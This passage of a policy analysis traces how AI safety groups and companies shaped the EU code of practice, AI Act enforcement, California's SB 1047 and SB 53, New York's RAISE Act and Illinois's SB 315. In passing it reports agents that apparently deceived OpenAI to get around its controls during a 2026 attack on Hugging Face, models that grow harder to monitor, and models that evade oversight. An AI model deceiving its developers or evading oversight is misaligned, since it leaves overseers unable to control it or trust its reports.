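This was probably the safety groups' clearest gain in the code, because it asks more of developers than the Act does and companies had opposed it. Bengio and the other chairs deserve much of the credit, since they put it in the first draft. It may also have helped that companies cared more about copyright. A representative of a non-profit working on AI governance told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry's resistance to external evaluation was nothing compared with its resistance on copyright. The chairs conceded more on that issue. In the third draft, they replaced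 a duty to check the copyright status of other people's datasets with one to make "reasonable efforts" to obtain information about them.

### The list of systemic risks

The second draft divided risks into two lists. Companies had to assess every risk on the first, which included nuclear risks and the loss of human oversight, but could choose whether to assess those on the second. Google and Microsoft asked the drafters, in identical wording, to move "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to the optional list. The chairs moved it in the third draft.

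The matching requests show that the two companies coordinated or copied from the same source, but they do not prove that the chairs followed the companies' advice. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital rights organisation CDT, offers another explanation, that the chairs read the Act too narrowly and counted a risk as systemic only if a model's most advanced capabilities caused it. Discrimination would fail that test because a fairly simple model can discriminate. But CDT pointed out that the Act itself mentions harmful bias and discrimination among the systemic risks.

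5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) protests that the Act requires developers to assess all systemic risks, even those that other companies also have duties to address. A group of current and former members of Parliament also wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, calling the reinterpretation of the Act "dangerous, undemocratic" (ANSA, 2025).

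These protests did not restore discrimination to the compulsory list. The final code names four risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. Signatories must also consider whether their models pose other systemic risks, including threats to fundamental rights, but they have more discretion in doing so.

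The result suited safety groups better than rights groups. There is no public evidence that any safety group asked for the assessment of discrimination risks to become optional. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute also criticised the Commission for disproportionately benefiting large technology companies. But rights campaigners had reason to be suspicious. Corporate Europe Observatory had argued in 2023 that talk of existential risk gave companies access to politicians while distracting from the harm AI was already doing.

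### Who signed

Developers could also threaten not to sign. Meta's chief lobbyist said the company would not sign unless the code changed significantly, and Google cast doubt on its participation. In April 2025, the US government's mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the code. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the exercise would be "a joke" if the companies didn't sign, so the drafters would have to concede enough to persuade them to.

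The Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents member governments, later confirmed that companies could use the code to show compliance with the Act, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign any of it but still has to obey the Act.

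### The Digital Omnibus

When the code appeared, technology companies were already pressing the Commission to delay enforcement of the Act. The Commission refused at the time, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. That November, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend several digital laws and postpone part of the AI Act.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back of digital rights* (2026) argues that the largest technology companies strongly influenced the Commission's proposals. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'Digital Omnibus' reflects key lobbying messaging from large tech companies* (2026), the researchers compared the Commission's text with the positions of the companies and their trade associations.

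As with the White House's AI Action Plan, a close match does not prove influence. The Commission had already made deregulation a priority, and in February 2025 Virkkunen promised to implement the AI Act in an "innovation-friendly" way. A fuller test would also count the requests the Commission turned down and compare the resulting success rate with that of other groups.

The Omnibus postponed most rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It postponed rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products, such as machinery, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. From 2 December 2026, it also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

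The delay also leaves more time to influence the technical standards that will explain how to meet the high-risk rules. In 2023, a participant in AI standard-setting told Corporate Europe Observatory that most non-profits lack the time and money to take part, while large companies can send staff and pay consultants who do not have to disclose their clients.

The rules for general-purpose models survived, and enforcement began on schedule on 2 August 2026. Safety groups had wanted this, but no published account shows that they saved the rules. A simpler explanation is that the high-risk rules affect many businesses, including European ones, whereas the strictest rules for general-purpose models affect only a handful of developers, most of them American. The general-purpose rules had also applied since August 2025, so companies had already spent a year preparing to comply.

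### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office can now demand documents, test models itself, order corrections and impose fines. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when these powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Days earlier, SaferAI and other organisations urged the Commission to use its powers with confidence. SaferAI's policy lead, Chloé Touzet, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years, and that the groups wanted to make their case before the first decisions instead of criticising them afterwards.

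The Office sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, but Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some requests concerned safety and security, including independent external evaluations. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the Office. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

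The questions about external evaluation suggest that the provision matters in practice, since companies that lobbied against it may now have to explain to a regulator how they meet it. But a request for information is an early step, and the Commission had not publicly announced a fine under these rules by early December 2026.

According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November for more details of their recent safety incidents. It asked how many there had been, whether they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. The attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents probably prompted these questions more than any campaign did, but without the Act the Commission would have had to rely on the companies to answer voluntarily.

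Some people close to the safety groups now formally advise the EU. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who helped build Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, chairs the Act's scientific panel, and Nicolas Moës, who has led the think tank The Future Society, is vice-chair. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of CDT's European branch co-chairs the Act's Advisory Forum with someone from a Portuguese AI company, and she represents non-commercial interests there. These positions give them regular contact with the AI Office, which still makes the enforcement decisions.

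Campaigners are also pressing EU leaders from outside. In an open letter that autumn, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain called for full enforcement, including fines and removing models from the market if necessary. They pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about their own models, and asked the EU to build its own capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

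## California: the vetoed SB 1047 and the law that followed, SB 53

In California, an advocacy group can write the first draft of a bill itself and look for a legislator to carry it, whereas in the EU, groups mostly commented on texts that officials and appointed experts had written. AI safety groups have done this with two major California bills. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in September 2024. A year later he signed the second, SB 53, which requires much less of developers.

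### What a bill's sponsor does

In California, the legislator whose name is on a bill is called its author, and the sponsor is whoever brought the author the idea or the wording, as Micheli (2024) explains in *Frequently Asked Questions about Sponsored Bills*. In Congress, the legislator is called the sponsor. California sponsors often write the talking points, testify first at hearings and lobby for the bill until the final vote, according to KQED's *For California's Powerful, Following the Law Often Means Writing It Yourself*. The legislature's lawyers produce the official text, but they may work from a sponsor's draft.

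Lobbyists in many other states try to influence legislators, but in California they have "taken center stage in lawmaking", according to the Columbia Journalism Review. One reason is that term limits force many legislators out before they become experts in anything. Inexperienced legislators have more use for a sponsor's expertise, and a small group may not even need its own lawyer to draft a bill. Legislative staff told KQED that the legislature's lawyers sometimes turn less influential groups' ideas into bills, although powerful groups use this service too.

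Kroeger (2022) found in *Groups as Lawmakers* that bills with outside sponsors made up 40% of those introduced in California between 1993 and 2014 and over 60% of those that became law. By these figures, a sponsored bill was more than twice as likely to pass as an unsponsored one. Part of the gap is presumably due to sponsors choosing bills with a good chance of passing, but sponsored bills were still more likely to pass when Kroeger compared similar bills.

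Legislators do not have to disclose a bill's sponsor, and some stopped naming sponsors after newspapers criticised sponsored bills in 2010. The safety groups' sponsorship is on the public record, so there is little doubt that they took part in both bills, but the record does not show which sentences they wrote.

### What SB 1047 would have required

State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco, who won a seat in Congress in 2026, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice (now Encode) and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns mainly on economic inequality.

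The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's executive order, if the computing power cost over $100 million. It aimed to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down and write a safety protocol. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause critical harm, and could not have released it if the risk was unreasonable. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

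SB 1047 would also have required developers to take "reasonable care", a standard that courts already use in negligence cases. A developer could not have met it just by writing a protocol and following it. If the protocol was poor, or much weaker than its competitors' protocols, the state attorney general could have used that against the company in court. Companies that had published voluntary safety policies would have become answerable for the quality of those policies.

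The Senate passed an early version of the bill by 32 votes to 1. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis for a hearing, opened with a warning from current and former OpenAI employees about companies' "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". The analysis called basic risk assessments "the bare minimum" that Californians should expect. Committee staff had evidently accepted much of the supporters' case, and the employees' warning allowed them to make it in the words of industry insiders.

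### The amendments of August 2024

On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly's appropriations committee, offering to support the bill if legislators amended it. Its main request was that the state hold companies responsible for catastrophes they caused instead of enforcing rules before any harm occurred, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024).

Wiener amended the bill on 15 August. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, listed the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The attorney general could now seek civil penalties from developers only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. False statements about compliance would no longer count as perjury. "Reasonable care" replaced "reasonable assurance", which companies might have read as a demand to guarantee that nothing would go wrong.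 The amendments also dropped a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and gave its most important duties to an existing state agency.

The amendments also addressed other criticisms. Supporters of open-source AI, models that anyone can download and modify, feared that small developers would become liable for models they had merely adapted. The amended bill exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. Wiener also dropped a requirement for developers and cloud companies to publish uniform prices, which both start-ups and larger companies had criticised.

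Some amendments made the bill stricter. They required developers to publish redacted versions of their safety protocols and audit reports, and introduced penalties for misrepresentation by auditors. The final bill also moved the start of compulsory audits from 2028, the date in the June text, to 2026.

On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and Anthropic's own proposal. The company believed the benefits now "likely outweigh" the costs, but it was not certain and did not endorse the bill. Fortune (2024) reported that Anthropic still worried about broad enforcement and extensive reporting duties. The amendments did not fully meet its main request, because the attorney general could still ask a court to stop a dangerous violation before anyone was hurt.

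Anthropic clearly influenced the bill. It made its requests in writing, several matching changes followed within weeks, and Wiener said he had addressed the "core concerns expressed by Anthropic and many others in the industry", according to Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law*. Few advocacy groups have such good evidence of their own influence. The sponsors had written much of the bill, but a developer willing to consider supporting it could still get large parts changed.

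### The opposition and the polls

The concessions did not satisfy the other large developers. Reuters' *Anthropic says California AI bill's benefits likely outweigh costs* describes objections from Google, Meta and OpenAI. OpenAI argued that Congress, not individual states, should regulate the risks of frontier models, and that the bill might drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Elon Musk, whose company xAI would also have had to comply, supported the bill.

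The National Venture Capital Association, an investor group, spoke for start-ups in its *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024), which warned of "severe unintended consequences" for innovation and the state's economy. Few start-ups spend $100 million on training one model, so hardly any would have had to comply directly. But many build products on models that Meta and others release for free, and these start-ups would have suffered if the bill had made those companies more cautious about releasing models. The August amendments reduced this risk by making developers responsible only for harm that their model had caused or materially enabled.

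Eight Democratic members of Congress from California also asked Newsom to veto the bill, which made it easier for a Democratic governor to do so. In a follow-up letter, the members acknowledged that the amendments had improved the bill but saw "substantial problems" in its basic design (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) supported the bill in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, calling it "the bare minimum for effective regulation" and pointing out that it did not require anyone to get a licence.

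Both sides claimed public support. In late August, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, found that 70% of Californians supported the bill and 13% opposed it. A poll for the California Chamber of Commerce, which lobbied against the bill, found 28% in favour and 46% against.

The wording of the questions explains most of the difference. The institute described a law that required safety tests and made developers liable if they caused a catastrophe after failing to take precautions. The Chamber described a new state agency, "state bureaucrats" and fines of tens of millions of dollars for small start-ups. The Chamber's wording was more misleading, because the bill did not apply to small start-ups. The institute's question was closer to the text but left out the opponents' arguments. Few respondents would have known much about SB 1047 beforehand,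 so the polls mainly measured reactions to the two descriptions. Neither poll showed Newsom how many voters would care if he vetoed the bill.

### Newsom's reasons for the veto

The Senate gave SB 1047 its final approval by 29 votes to 9, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener. The bill's sponsors had won every vote, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The legislature can override a veto by a two-thirds vote in each house, but has not done so for more than 40 years.

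Newsom objected that the bill applied strict standards to models because of their size, without adequately considering whether they were used in high-risk settings (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). He also argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so rules for the largest ones could give the public a false sense of security.

Newsom had a point that the bill would miss some dangerous small models. The state agency could have changed the computing threshold, but only the legislature could have lowered the $100 million minimum, so the bill would not have covered a cheap model that was good at designing viruses. That is a reason to add a rule for such models, but a weak reason to leave the largest models without any. Like Britain's point-of-use rules, rules tied to high-risk settings would also miss a model that escapes during testing.

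SB 53 gives more reason to doubt that size was Newsom's decisive objection to SB 1047. He signed SB 53 even though it also defines frontier models by the computing power used to train them and reserves most of its duties for companies with large revenues. Shortly before vetoing SB 1047, he publicly expressed concern about its chilling effect on open-source developers. This was one of the industry's main arguments, but the overlap doesn't show which company, investor or politician persuaded him, if any did.

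### The governor's working group and SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend an approach to frontier AI. The group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047, so the group was hard to dismiss as a front for the safety movement.

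The group's final report appeared in June 2025. It found growing evidence of severe risks and recommended more transparency about safety practices, a system for reporting incidents, and stronger protection for whistleblowers. It did not endorse any bill.

Wiener based SB 53 on these recommendations. Encode and Economic Security California Action returned as sponsors, joined by the Secure AI Project, a newer safety group. In a letter reproduced in *SB 53* (2025), the California Senate Rules Committee's analysis for legislators, the sponsors and their allies matched the bill's provisions one by one to passages from the report. Newsom could not have called the bill's main ideas unreasonable without rejecting his own experts' advice.

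The supporters also stressed that the bill's requirements were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". This made it hard for developers to complain about the cost, but it also meant conceding that the law might change little.

A wide coalition supported SB 53, including the California Federation of Labor Unions, the service workers' union SEIU, Common Sense Media, the California Democratic Party and many safety groups. The listed opponents included the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and other trade associations, but no large developer. Google and Meta belong to several of these associations and could let them oppose the bill publicly.

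Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September 2025, days before the final votes. OpenAI sent subpoenas to some of the bill's supporters while the bill was pending. In August, it had asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with state rules if they followed comparable federal or European ones. The final law partly allows this, since the state may accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict. After Newsom signed the bill, Meta called it a positive step.

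The last amendments, on 5 September, reduced the attorney general's role. The supporters' letter describes an earlier draft in which companies would have reported incidents to the attorney general, who could also have used regulations to update which developers the law covered. Under the final law, companies report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature. The public record does not show who asked for these changes.

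### How the two bills compare

The table compares the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) with the signed text of SB 53, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025).

| | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Covered developers | Those that train a model with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, or do very large fine-tuning of one | Those that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning; most duties apply only if annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
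| Safety plans | Write and follow a protocol, be able to shut the model down, take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, and not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a summary of the risk assessments for each new model |
| Audits | Independent audit every year from 2026 | None, but developers must disclose how far they involved third-party evaluators |
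| Incident reports | To the attorney general within 72 hours | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days; to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Whistleblowers | Employees in general, plus contractors and unpaid advisers who work on critical risks | Employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical incidents; other state law still protects staff who report violations |
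| Penalties | For violations that cause harm or an imminent threat, up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, then up to 30% for later violations; also damages | Up to $1 million per violation |

The groups gave up the duty of care, the central part of SB 1047. Under SB 53, a company must follow its own framework, and the attorney general can penalise it if it doesn't. But the company largely decides what to commit to in the framework, and the attorney general cannot penalise it for committing to too little. The company may also weaken the framework later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

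SB 53 has a much lower maximum penalty than SB 1047 did. SB 1047 would have covered models that cost at least $100 million to train, and its maximum fine for a first violation would have been at least $10 million. SB 53's maximum is $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that qualifies as a large developer. However, the attorney general can seek this fine over a missing report, without proving that anyone was harmed or in danger.

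SB 53 also defines incidents more narrowly. SB 1047 would have covered events that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, such as a model acting on its own in a way no user had asked for. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 injured nobody, so OpenAI would probably have had to report it only if the agents had deceived the company to get around its controls and had shown a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Developers might therefore not have to report the kind of incident that safety groups most want governments to learn about.

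But the groups gained some provisions that SB 1047 did not contain. Large developers must regularly summarize for the state any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, including the risk that a model will evade oversight. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Both provisions cover information that outsiders would otherwise struggle to get, although the internal assessments remain confidential.

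A binding transparency law was worth having when the alternative was no state law on frontier models. Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and legislators in New York and Illinois later used it as a model. The sponsors deserve substantial credit because they revived the idea after the veto and turned a report that endorsed no bill into legislation. SB 1047 also helped despite its defeat, since Newsom set up the working group in response to it. But he had already rejected a bill based on liability, and the sponsors could get him to sign only a much weaker one.

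### The child-safety ballot initiatives

Groups that cannot persuade the governor can go directly to the voters. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that campaigns on children and technology, did this in October 2025, after Newsom vetoed a bill to restrict companion chatbots for children. It proposed a ballot initiative on the subject for November 2026. This kind of initiative needs about 547,000 valid signatures, and groups usually have to pay people to collect them.

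OpenAI filed a rival initiative in December. If voters approve two conflicting measures in California, the one with more votes prevails, so a company with enough money for advertising could defeat a strict measure by promoting a milder one. Even if the milder measure lost, the group behind the strict one would have to spend much more on its campaign and explain to voters why its child-safety measure was better.

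In January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media combined their proposals, and OpenAI committed $10 million to the joint campaign. The threat of a vote had led OpenAI to negotiate the text of a law with a non-profit. But OpenAI's rival initiative had also given Common Sense Media a strong reason to compromise, and other child-safety groups were not part of the negotiations.

The legislature then passed its own rules for companion chatbots. SB 1119, which Newsom signed in September 2026, requires independent child-safety audits of chatbot operators, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. The joint initiative had also proposed such audits. Concern about harm to children, a more familiar issue, thus led to the kind of compulsory audit that AI safety groups had failed to get for catastrophic risks in SB 53.

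### The audit laws of 2026

On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two laws about who may audit AI systems. AB 1405 sets up a public register of auditors, as StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports. From 2029, only registered auditors may assess whether a company's controls comply with state law, and they may not check their own earlier work or have a financial interest that would reasonably be expected to affect their judgement. SB 813 adds a voluntary tier of "independent verification organisations" that meet criteria set by the state.

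Neither law requires a developer to have an audit, but according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, an audit can help a company reduce its legal liability for harm. SB 1047, by contrast, would have imposed both audits and liability. The incentive could make developers safer without a mandate if the audits are rigorous, but a company could use a lax audit to buy some legal protection without becoming any safer.

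OpenAI supported both laws, although it had opposed SB 1047. It also urged Congress to adopt mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both laws because it feared separate auditing rules for California while national and international standards were still developing.

It is less clear how AI safety groups judged the laws, because neither Xinhua nor CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes one. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, argued, as these groups have in their campaigns, that the industry should not "grade its own homework". Of what the sponsors of SB 1047 had asked for, the laws provide qualified auditors but no obligation to use them. The laws also may not apply to the audits that six companies promised in the White House accord later that month,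 because the register covers only audits for compliance with state law.

On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to meet some of the laws' deadlines about a year early and convened another expert group to recommend ways to strengthen California's AI safety laws. His order also raises the possibility of placing verification organisations inside frontier AI companies and of a government-verified "kill switch". SB 1047 would have required something simpler, that developers be able to shut down their own models.

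## New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315

When Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, New York's legislature had already passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, but only after legislators agreed to replace most of it with California's wording. Illinois used much of the same wording in 2026 and added a requirement for an annual independent audit, which neither of the other states had imposed.

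### The bill that New York passed

Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025, and the legislature passed it on 12 June, according to the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to the RAISE Act* (2025). In New York, a bill's "sponsor" is the legislator who carries it, so sponsorship doesn't show which outside groups helped draft it. The legislators' announcement of the signing, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), doesn't credit any group with writing the bill.

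The RAISE Act's wording is a better clue to safety groups' influence. The bill shared SB 1047's thresholds for computing power and training cost, its 72-hour deadline for incident reports and its ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Safety groups had sponsored SB 1047, so some of their ideas probably made it into the New York bill whether or not they worked directly with Bores and Gounardes.

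The New York bill was narrower in other ways. It did not require audits or include rules for cloud companies, and it set a higher threshold for critical harm, which it defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

### Bargaining after the vote

After the legislature passed SB 1047, Newsom could only sign or veto it. A New York governor can also ask for chapter amendments, which are changes that legislative leaders promise to enact in a second bill if the governor signs the first. The promise is not binding, but no legislature has broken it, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* (2025). Hochul has used chapter amendments more than any earlier governor, on roughly one in seven of the bills sent to her.

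The practice favours whoever has access to the governor, because a few people negotiate the new text in private after the hearings and votes are over. The governor can also threaten a veto, which would leave the bill's supporters with nothing. Hochul didn't have to decide until December, so companies had six months after the vote to make their case to her.

Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reports that unnamed AI companies and start-ups pressed for major changes and suggested that the bill follow SB 53 more closely. On 9 December, Hochul sent legislators a proposal that replaced the text of the RAISE Act with a near copy of SB 53. She reportedly threatened to veto the bill if they refused, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). That week, a super PAC began attacking Bores, who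 was running for Congress, over the bill.

Hochul's proposal removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and the duty to reduce risks to a reasonable level. It probably only narrowed the duty to report security incidents, because SB 53 requires incident reports too, and City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes a 15-day deadline in her proposal. A source told Axios, however, that the proposal removed this duty.

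In her signing memo, Hochul objected that the original bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That was a fair criticism of terms such as "unreasonable risk", which courts would have had to interpret. But she could have asked for clearer definitions without deleting the ban.

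The evidence of industry influence is fairly strong. Companies asked for something like SB 53, and Hochul proposed SB 53's text almost word for word. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* also attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry. But Hochul had her own reason to copy California, since a shared standard is easier to defend than a stricter one that only New York has. She called the result "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states".

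The groups that had sponsored SB 53 as a compromise therefore unintentionally gave opponents of a stronger bill in New York a respectable alternative that another Democratic governor had already signed.

### What the legislators recovered

The talks seemed to stall because Hochul treated her proposal as a best offer. Legislators then won back the 72-hour deadline and the requirement that companies report an incident when they have good reason to believe it has occurred, without waiting until they are certain. The maximum fine for repeat violations rose to $3 million.

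Another change requires developers to describe "in detail" in their published safety plans how they "handle" various risks. California's wording is how a company "approaches" them. A vague plan is easier to challenge under New York's wording, and the attorney general can seek a fine when a company fails to publish a compliant plan.

Legislators introduced the second bill in January 2026, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The table compares the original bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), with the replacement text in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

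| | Bill as passed in June 2025 | Law as amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | No release if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban; large developers must describe how they review risks before release |
| Developers covered | Those that have trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on computing power to train such models | Most duties apply only if annual revenue exceeds $500 million; other developers of frontier models have lighter duties |
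| Incident deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Reportable incidents | Critical harm, and events that demonstrably raise its risk, such as theft of a model | Mostly events that cause injury, death or catastrophic damage, plus some cases in which a model deceives its developer |
| Overseeing office | No new office; reports go to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by large developers |
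| Maximum penalties | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations; court orders | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The legislators kept the 72-hour reporting deadline but accepted SB 53's narrower definition of an incident. The original bill could have required a developer to report the theft of a powerful model by that deadline, but under the amended law the developer probably would not have to report the theft until it led to an injury or a catastrophe.

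The switch from computing costs to revenue creates another gap, because a start-up might raise billions from investors and train a frontier model before it has many customers. City & State New York notes that the original test would also have covered Chinese companies with lower revenues. The amended law still requires smaller frontier developers to report incidents and publish basic information about their models, but its fines for breaking these rules apply only to large developers.

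The new office is the most promising addition, because it can write rules and consider further reporting requirements without going back to the legislature. From 2028, it must also publish an annual report with any changes to the law it recommends. Safety groups that could not take part in the talks with Hochul will be able to lobby this office, but so will the companies that pay for it. The public will see only anonymised summaries of the incident reports.

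Bores said that the deal had "proved that SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety". The deal did go further than SB 53 on reporting and oversight, but it did not restore the release ban, and its maximum fines were a tenth of those legislators had originally passed.

### Illinois adds an audit

Illinois moved much faster. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which State Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed on 11 May 2026, replaced the entire text of a bill from the previous year. The Senate passed SB 315 52 to 5 on 21 May, and the House passed it 110 to 0 six days later, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

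From 2028, SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. This requirement has "no analog in California or New York law", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, reports that New York required a single audit, but neither the bill New York's legislature passed nor the amended law requires one.

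An earlier Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act*, would have required developers to hire a third-party auditor every year and publish the report. SB 1047 had also included annual audits. Edly-Allen included the audit requirement in her first AI-related draft of SB 315, but the public record does not show who suggested it to her. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which had also sponsored SB 53, was one of the advocates who helped shape the bill, so his group is a plausible source.

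OpenAI and Anthropic both testified in favour of SB 315. TechNet, the trade association that had opposed SB 53, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, complained that audits were expensive and that Illinois was departing from the framework the three states were supposed to share. Schweikert (2026) reports both objections in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* and names no large developer among the critics.

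The complaint about cost was weak, because a start-up with no lawyers is unlikely to have $500 million in annual revenue. The network's director, Jeremy Kudon, argued more convincingly that companies adapting someone else's large model might count as frontier developers. But even those companies would need an audit only if they passed the revenue threshold.

TechNet's concern about standards was more serious. The first draft required only that audits be "consistent with best practices", and the Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, said nothing in it would stop his next-door neighbour from working as an auditor. Legislators then amended the draft in response to requests from the state's emergency management agency, the Secure AI Project, Anthropic and Senate Republicans.

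The final text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires auditors to have relevant expertise and follow accepted auditing standards. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the audit's result. These rules largely resolved Curran's objection, and he became a co-sponsor the day the House voted.

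Other amendments also favored developers. Legislators delayed the first audits and the duty to publish a safety framework from 2027 to 2028. The first draft would have let the state request the auditor's report with only the redactions required by federal law. The final law also lets a company redact trade secrets and information that could harm security. The company can make auditors work on its premises and restrict their note-taking. Some secrecy is sensible when a report describes how to steal or misuse a model, but officials will find it harder to judge whether the auditor did a good job.

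No public document shows which organisation requested each amendment. The Secure AI Project and Anthropic both clearly had access, but the available evidence is not enough to determine how much each was responsible for the changes.

### Why the audit duty passed

The required audits cover only whether a developer has followed its own safety framework and the law's publication rules, not whether its models are safe. Wisor gave the example of a company that promises to do "A, B, C, and D" and does all of them, but still releases something risky. He wanted outside evaluators to help judge when a model is ready for release, which the law does not require.

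SB 1047 had combined audits with a duty of care and potentially large penalties. Newsom did not give audits as his main reason for vetoing it, so the veto does not prove that audits alone were unacceptable. Illinois legislators took most of their bill from laws that governors in two other states had already signed, so the audit was one of the few new provisions to debate.

The support of OpenAI and Anthropic probably helped too. OpenAI had told an Illinois Senate committee in April that it was open to states setting a common direction if Congress did not act. Both companies already published safety frameworks, so they had much of the material an auditor would need. A developer that follows its framework may welcome audits if it suspects its competitors do not follow theirs.

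Recent events had also made the risks easier to explain. Anthropic had announced Mythos in April, and the bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, cited the model as a reason Illinois needed the law. Wisor's safety group lacked inside information, so it used what developers had published about themselves. Wisor told legislators that three leading companies had reported that their own models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon.

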